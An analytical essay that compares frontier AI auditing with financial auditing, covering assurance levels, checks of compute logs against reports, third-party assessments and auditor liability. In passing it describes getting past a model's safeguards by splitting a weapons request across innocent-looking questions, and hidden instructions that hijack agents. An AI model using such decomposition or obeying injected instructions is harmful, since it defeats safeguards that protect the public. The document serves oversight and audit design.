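A signed statement from the developer is the easiest part of the audit model to copy. METR's checklist for OpenAI shows that a developer will answer the kind of questions such a statement would cover, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes written representations even in the lightest audit it proposes.

AI reviewers have no standard wording and no rule for what to do when a developer refuses to confirm something. Under ISA 580, a financial auditor must disclaim an opinion if management will not confirm that it has recorded all transactions. An AI reviewer could put a similar rule in its contract without a new law or better testing methods.

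An executive who has never heard of an alarming test could honestly sign the statement, as with a financial representation letter, so the statement would be most useful after an omission was discovered.

### Tests that the reviewer chooses

Letting the reviewer choose the tests is the part of the audit model most likely to find, before release, a danger that the developer never tested for. Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot helps with weapons and hacking, but doesn't test it for political persuasion. A reviewer who may only check the developer's tests can confirm every figure and never learn that the chatbot is good at talking people out of voting. A reviewer who chooses the tests might discover this, but only if they think to test for persuasion.

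Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide what to measure, how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success, and to change the scope as they learn more. To do this, auditors need more than the public product. If the product's filters block a question about viruses, the auditor learns something about the filters but little about what the model could do if somebody bypassed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend access to versions without safeguards.

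They also want developers to promise not to look at the auditor's test questions or train models on them. Financial auditors vary their tests from year to year for a similar reason.

### Comparing the report with the computing logs

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. Each run consists of 100 tasks, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model completes 30% or more of them in any valid run. The developer's report lists 40 runs from March to May. The average success rate is 21% and the highest is 27%.

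The reviewer re-scores all 40 runs and finds no mistakes. The reviewer then obtains the computing logs, which list the jobs that ran on the developer's machines, and traces every evaluation run of this model from the logs to the report. The logs show 52 runs, so 12 are missing from the report.

| Missing runs | Number | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 7 | Whether error records confirm the crash, and how well the model was doing when the run stopped |
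| Duplicates | 3 | Which result the developer reported |
| Finished with worse results | 2 | Why staff left them out |

The crashes and duplicates may be harmless, but the labels alone are not proof. Staff can stop a run that is going badly and record it as a crash. Duplicates matter because a model's answers vary between attempts, so two runs with the same setup might score 22% and 29%. A developer that always reports the lower score makes its model look safer without falsifying any results.

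In the two finished runs, the model completed 34% and 38% of the tasks. Including them barely changes the average:

**(40 × 21% + 34% + 38%) ÷ 42 = 21.7%**

But both are above the 30% limit, so either could have forced the company to add safeguards.

The comparison shows that the report omitted two completed runs that bore directly on a safety decision, but not why. Somebody may have hidden them, or an engineer may have excluded them because the answers had leaked into the model's instructions. The second explanation is more convincing if the team wrote down its rules for excluding runs before seeing any scores. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which scientists call pre-registration.

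This review works only if the logs are complete. If the two bad runs took place on rented machines that the logs do not cover, the reviewer would find 50 runs and 10 plausibly explained gaps, and would wrongly conclude that nothing important was missing. The same could happen if staff had labelled the runs as training or deleted their log entries.

An auditor can check a list of payments against the bank balance, and a reviewer can try something similar with computing power. Suppose the developer has 1,000 chips, which could supply this much computing time in April:

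**1,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 720,000 chip-hours**

If the logs account for 99% of that time, 7,200 chip-hours remain unexplained. One evaluation run takes 150 chip-hours, so the unexplained time is enough for 48 more runs, which is more than the developer reported for the whole three months.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. They see it mainly as a way to find large undisclosed uses of computing power, such as a secret training run. A run that tests a finished model can be too small to notice in the totals. They also say compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors doing lighter audits will probably have to take the company's word about computing use.

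The reviewer therefore needs other records too, such as cloud computing bills and staff messages about results. These sources help most if no single mistake can affect them all. Anthropic's bioweapon filter and its logs lacked this independence, because one software flag switched off both.

Even perfect logs contain no information about a risk that nobody tested. If the developer never ran a persuasion test, it will be missing from both the logs and the report, so comparing the two will not expose the gap.

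### Events after the report

A financial auditor looks at payments made in January because they can reveal debts missing from the December accounts. Similarly, an AI reviewer can look at what users and staff discover after the tests to check for problems the tests missed.

Suppose the developer publishes its report on 1 June, and on 20 June a security researcher gets the model to break into a water company's control system in a test laboratory. If the developer has not changed the model or its tools, the model could already do this on 1 June and the tests missed it. If the developer gave the model a new hacking tool on 10 June, the ability may be new and the report may have been correct when published. The reviewer needs a dated record of changes to distinguish these cases, just as the building firm's auditor needs the date the scaffold fell.

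Outdated reports are a bigger problem for AI than for accounts, because a December balance sheet always describes 31 December, but people may read a June evaluation as a description of the model they are using in August. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when an important assumption stops being true, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of fast-changing systems. These measures would go further than a financial audit, since auditors have no duty to keep searching after they sign their report. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

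Later events can reveal even unforeseen dangers, although sometimes only after they have hurt someone. The reviewer needs a continuing right to information to learn about these events. California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but a past reviewer may hear of one only from the news.

### Publishing what the reviewer could not check

Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report name any risks or information the auditor excluded and give the reason, such as a small budget or a refusal of access. A reader who learns that the developer withheld its computing logs knows that unreported runs are possible.

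The paper says auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that they should count the refusal against the company. It cites ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. But under those standards, a refusal usually leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and assuming that the missing logs contain unfavorable evidence would go further.

A published limitation would also put less pressure on an AI developer than on a listed company, because no equivalent of the SEC's rule stops a developer from releasing a model after an incomplete review. The reviewer can therefore disclose that a review was incomplete without causing a crisis, but the developer has less reason to hand over the logs.

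### What would need new rules

Accounting rules specify when the building firm must record a lawsuit. AI developers have no comparable recognition test for deciding whether they must report a crashed run, a trial with five tasks or an engineer's afternoon of informal questions. A standard-setter could settle this for test runs fairly easily, for example by requiring developers to report every run that produced a score. Deciding when a worry in a staff message becomes a risk the company has identified would be harder.

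AI reviewers also lack a monetary measure of materiality. The washing-machine company's auditor can add an unpaid repair bill to an unpaid timber bill and compare the total with a €750,000 limit, but a reviewer has no common unit for adding two missing hacking runs to a missing biology test. The reviewer can instead ask whether the omission could have changed a decision, as it could with the 34% and 38% runs. This works only where the developer has set a threshold, and developers can change their own thresholds.

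Financial auditors get much of their best evidence from trading partners, who want to be paid. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar claim to its tests. The closest equivalents to trading partners are cloud providers and the outside evaluators that a developer hires. A reviewer could write to each evaluator and ask which tests it ran, much as auditors write to suppliers whose balance in the ledger is zero. Confidentiality agreements would have to allow a reply, and the reviewer would need to know who the evaluators are. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers sometimes do not disclose this.

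Projection from a sample applies only partly to AI evaluations. Auditors can estimate the unrecorded debts among small payments because they have a list of all the payments. A reviewer can do the same with a developer's records. If 6 of 200 randomly selected transcripts have the wrong score, the best estimate for all 5,000 is 150. But there is no list of every request that people might make of a model, and attackers keep trying requests until one works rather than choosing them at random. If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests that a reviewer wrote, the reviewer cannot calculate from that result how many other dangerous requests it would answer.

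### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely more on the company's statements at the lower levels and try to rule out deception at the higher ones.

| Level | Typical work | Omissions it could find | Omissions it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems and anything deliberately hidden |
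| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
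| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither of those two levels was feasible in January 2026, and the paper's guess was that they might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon. METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools since October already goes well beyond AAL-1 in some respects.

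An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the two bad runs in the hacking example. An AAL-2 auditor might find them, but an auditor who checked a random half of the 52 log entries would have about a one in four chance of missing both.

The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looks, and a separate part of the proposal lists four kinds of risk that audits would cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The proposal compares this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is reassuring about familiar dangers, but past incidents cannot show whether the list covers dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. The proposal also leaves out slow changes to society,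 such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so an AAL-4 audit could ignore these changes and still count as complete under the proposal.

Auditors would start with criteria from laws, standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, and experts would supply criteria for new risks that these do not cover. A developer could then not weaken the audit by promising very little. But AI auditors would have to help set the criteria, whereas financial auditors apply accounting rules that the IASB writes. Two AI auditors might set different criteria, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

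The paper proposes fixing the criteria in advance, standardising contracts and creating an oversight body similar to the PCAOB that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Until such a body exists, the choice of auditor may matter as much as the level of assurance. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain from more auditing, although the paper also recommends finding ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the companies they audit.

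Under this proposal, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, so readers could hold the auditor accountable if it never considered persuasion. The developer would still be responsible for the accuracy of its claims and for anything it withheld.

### The developers' approach and internal audit

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside reviewers a smaller role. The forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes three ways its members use outsiders.

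In a **confirmatory assessment**, the reviewer checks the developer's own work. The reviewer may repeat tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review the argument that leads from the results to a safety decision. This can reveal some omissions, such as a set of biology tests that covers expert users but not novices, or a developer citing only the evidence that supports its conclusion.

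Repeating the 40 reported hacking runs would not directly reveal the other two. But the forum suggests concentrating on results close to a threshold, and a reviewer who repeated the 27% run might get 35% and question the difference. The forum warns that exact replication is often impossible because a model's answers vary naturally and there are limits on what developers can share.

In a **robustness assessment**, the reviewer uses its own methods or tries to break the model's safeguards. This can reveal dangers that the developer's tests miss. For example, a model might refuse a direct request for help making a weapon but answer when the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking questions.

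In **supplementation**, outside experts help the developer design or run its tests. A virologist might notice a danger that the company's engineers overlooked. But someone who helped design the tests should not later act as an independent judge of whether they were complete.

The developer decides when to bring in outside reviewers and how deeply they review. The forum also recommends giving them only the minimum information they need. This protects trade secrets but makes omissions harder to find, because reviewers often cannot explain why they need a particular log until they have seen it.

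The forum does not assign responsibility for omissions, but it says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes and do not replace them. In practice, this leaves the developer responsible for the overall list of tests. A reviewer would be responsible, at most, for the work it agreed to do.

Internal auditors are company employees who check other employees' work and usually report to the board. The White House accord asks AI developers to set up a similar team. Its members would know where the logs are and could compare them with draft reports every month, so they may be better placed than a visiting reviewer to catch an overlooked run. They are in a weaker position to catch a run that senior managers want to hide. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. If an internal auditor misses something,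 the company remains responsible to outsiders.

### The AICPA–AIUC certification

In October 2026 the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a certification for AI systems. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

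The certification combines two existing schemes, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents and includes tests of the agents themselves. KPMG (2026) put one of its agents, which interviews staff to collect their expertise, through more than 900 AIUC-1 tests. These covered problems such as invented facts and hidden instructions designed to hijack the agent.

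A published standard gives the reviewer something close to a recognition test. If AIUC-1 requires a test and the company skipped it, the reviewer can identify the omission. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that provides AI assurance, so it can change much faster than accounting rules. But a company can pass every required test and still have a problem that the standard does not cover. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risks.

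The scheme also addresses a different question from METR's reviews. A business buying a customer service agent wants to know whether the agent will leak data or invent refunds. A certificate for that agent provides little evidence about whether the company that built the underlying model has reported all its bioweapon tests.

In an ordinary SOC 2 report, management describes its system and asserts that the description is fair, and the accountant gives an opinion. If the new certification keeps this arrangement, management will be responsible for anything it leaves out of the description, and the accountant will be responsible for the quality of the examination.

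| Approach | Who chooses the tests | Who answers for an omission |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | The auditor | The developer for its claims and what it withholds; the lead auditor for scope and conclusions |
| Confirmatory assessment | Mainly the developer | In practice, the developer |
| Robustness assessment | The reviewer, within the agreed access | In practice, the developer; the reviewer answers for its own tests |
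| Internal audit | The company's internal auditors | The company |
| AICPA–AIUC certification | Largely the AIUC-1 standard | Probably management for its description and the accountant for the examination |

### Can anyone sign for unknown risks?

A completeness statement is meaningless if it takes the form "we have reported every risk". Nobody knows all the risks, so a chief executive cannot know whether the statement is true, and a reviewer has no record to check it against. Financial managers do not sign anything so broad either. They sign their letter only to the best of their knowledge and belief.

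AI developers could sign narrower statements:

| Statement | What a reviewer could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have reported all evaluation runs of this model that produced a score between 1 March and 31 May" | Computing logs, cloud bills and staff messages | Tests that nobody ran |
| "We have reported all risks we identified" | Lists of risks, minutes and interviews with staff | Risks that nobody identified |
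| "We searched for risks in the following ways" | Records of the search and the people consulted | Risks that the search missed |

In the hacking example, the statement about evaluation runs would be false. The two bad runs and the three duplicates all produced scores, so the developer should have reported at least 45 runs instead of 40. The reviewer can prove this without deciding how dangerous the model is or whether anyone meant to deceive.

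A developer could evade a narrow statement by calling an alarming test "research" rather than "evaluation", or by running it just outside the period covered, such as on 1 June. The statement therefore has to define a run by what staff did, whatever they called it, and the reviewer should look at records from just outside the period, as auditors do in a cutoff test.

The statement about identified risks has a more serious weakness, because a developer that avoids looking for risks has fewer to report. A manager might tell staff not to write their worries down. Requiring the developer to describe its search helps, since a reviewer can then object, for example, that nobody consulted an expert on elections. ISSA 5000 similarly requires the practitioner to examine how a company chose the topics in its sustainability report. The reviewer would still need to run its own tests, because a well-documented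 search can miss something important.

### Would an open scope ruin the reviewers?

The other objection is that if reviewers may investigate anything, a court might hold them financially liable for everything they failed to find. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes $1 billion of property damage, which is roughly 1,700 to 3,300 times the estimated fee for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Developers might also sue auditors over an honest but damaging report.

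Financial auditors have the right to examine anything, but they owe only reasonable care. The objection mistakes that right for a promise to examine everything. An AI reviewer could likewise have open access and give a conclusion on a few defined statements. A reviewer who confirms that the report contains all scored runs has not promised that the model is safe, and the published report should make this clear.

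Narrower conclusions reduce the risk of a huge claim but do not remove it. In *Caparo*, the auditor was not liable to an investor who had lost money, but English courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Somebody injured in an AI-assisted attack might rely on that case, although the attacker's deliberate act would make it harder to prove that the reviewer caused the harm.

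Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited legal safe harbour for auditors who acted in good faith and followed established best practices. They also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. AI auditing has few established practices, however, so an auditor today could not be sure of qualifying for the safe harbour. Developers could offer some protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate over honest findings, but that would not stop other people harmed by the model from suing the auditor.
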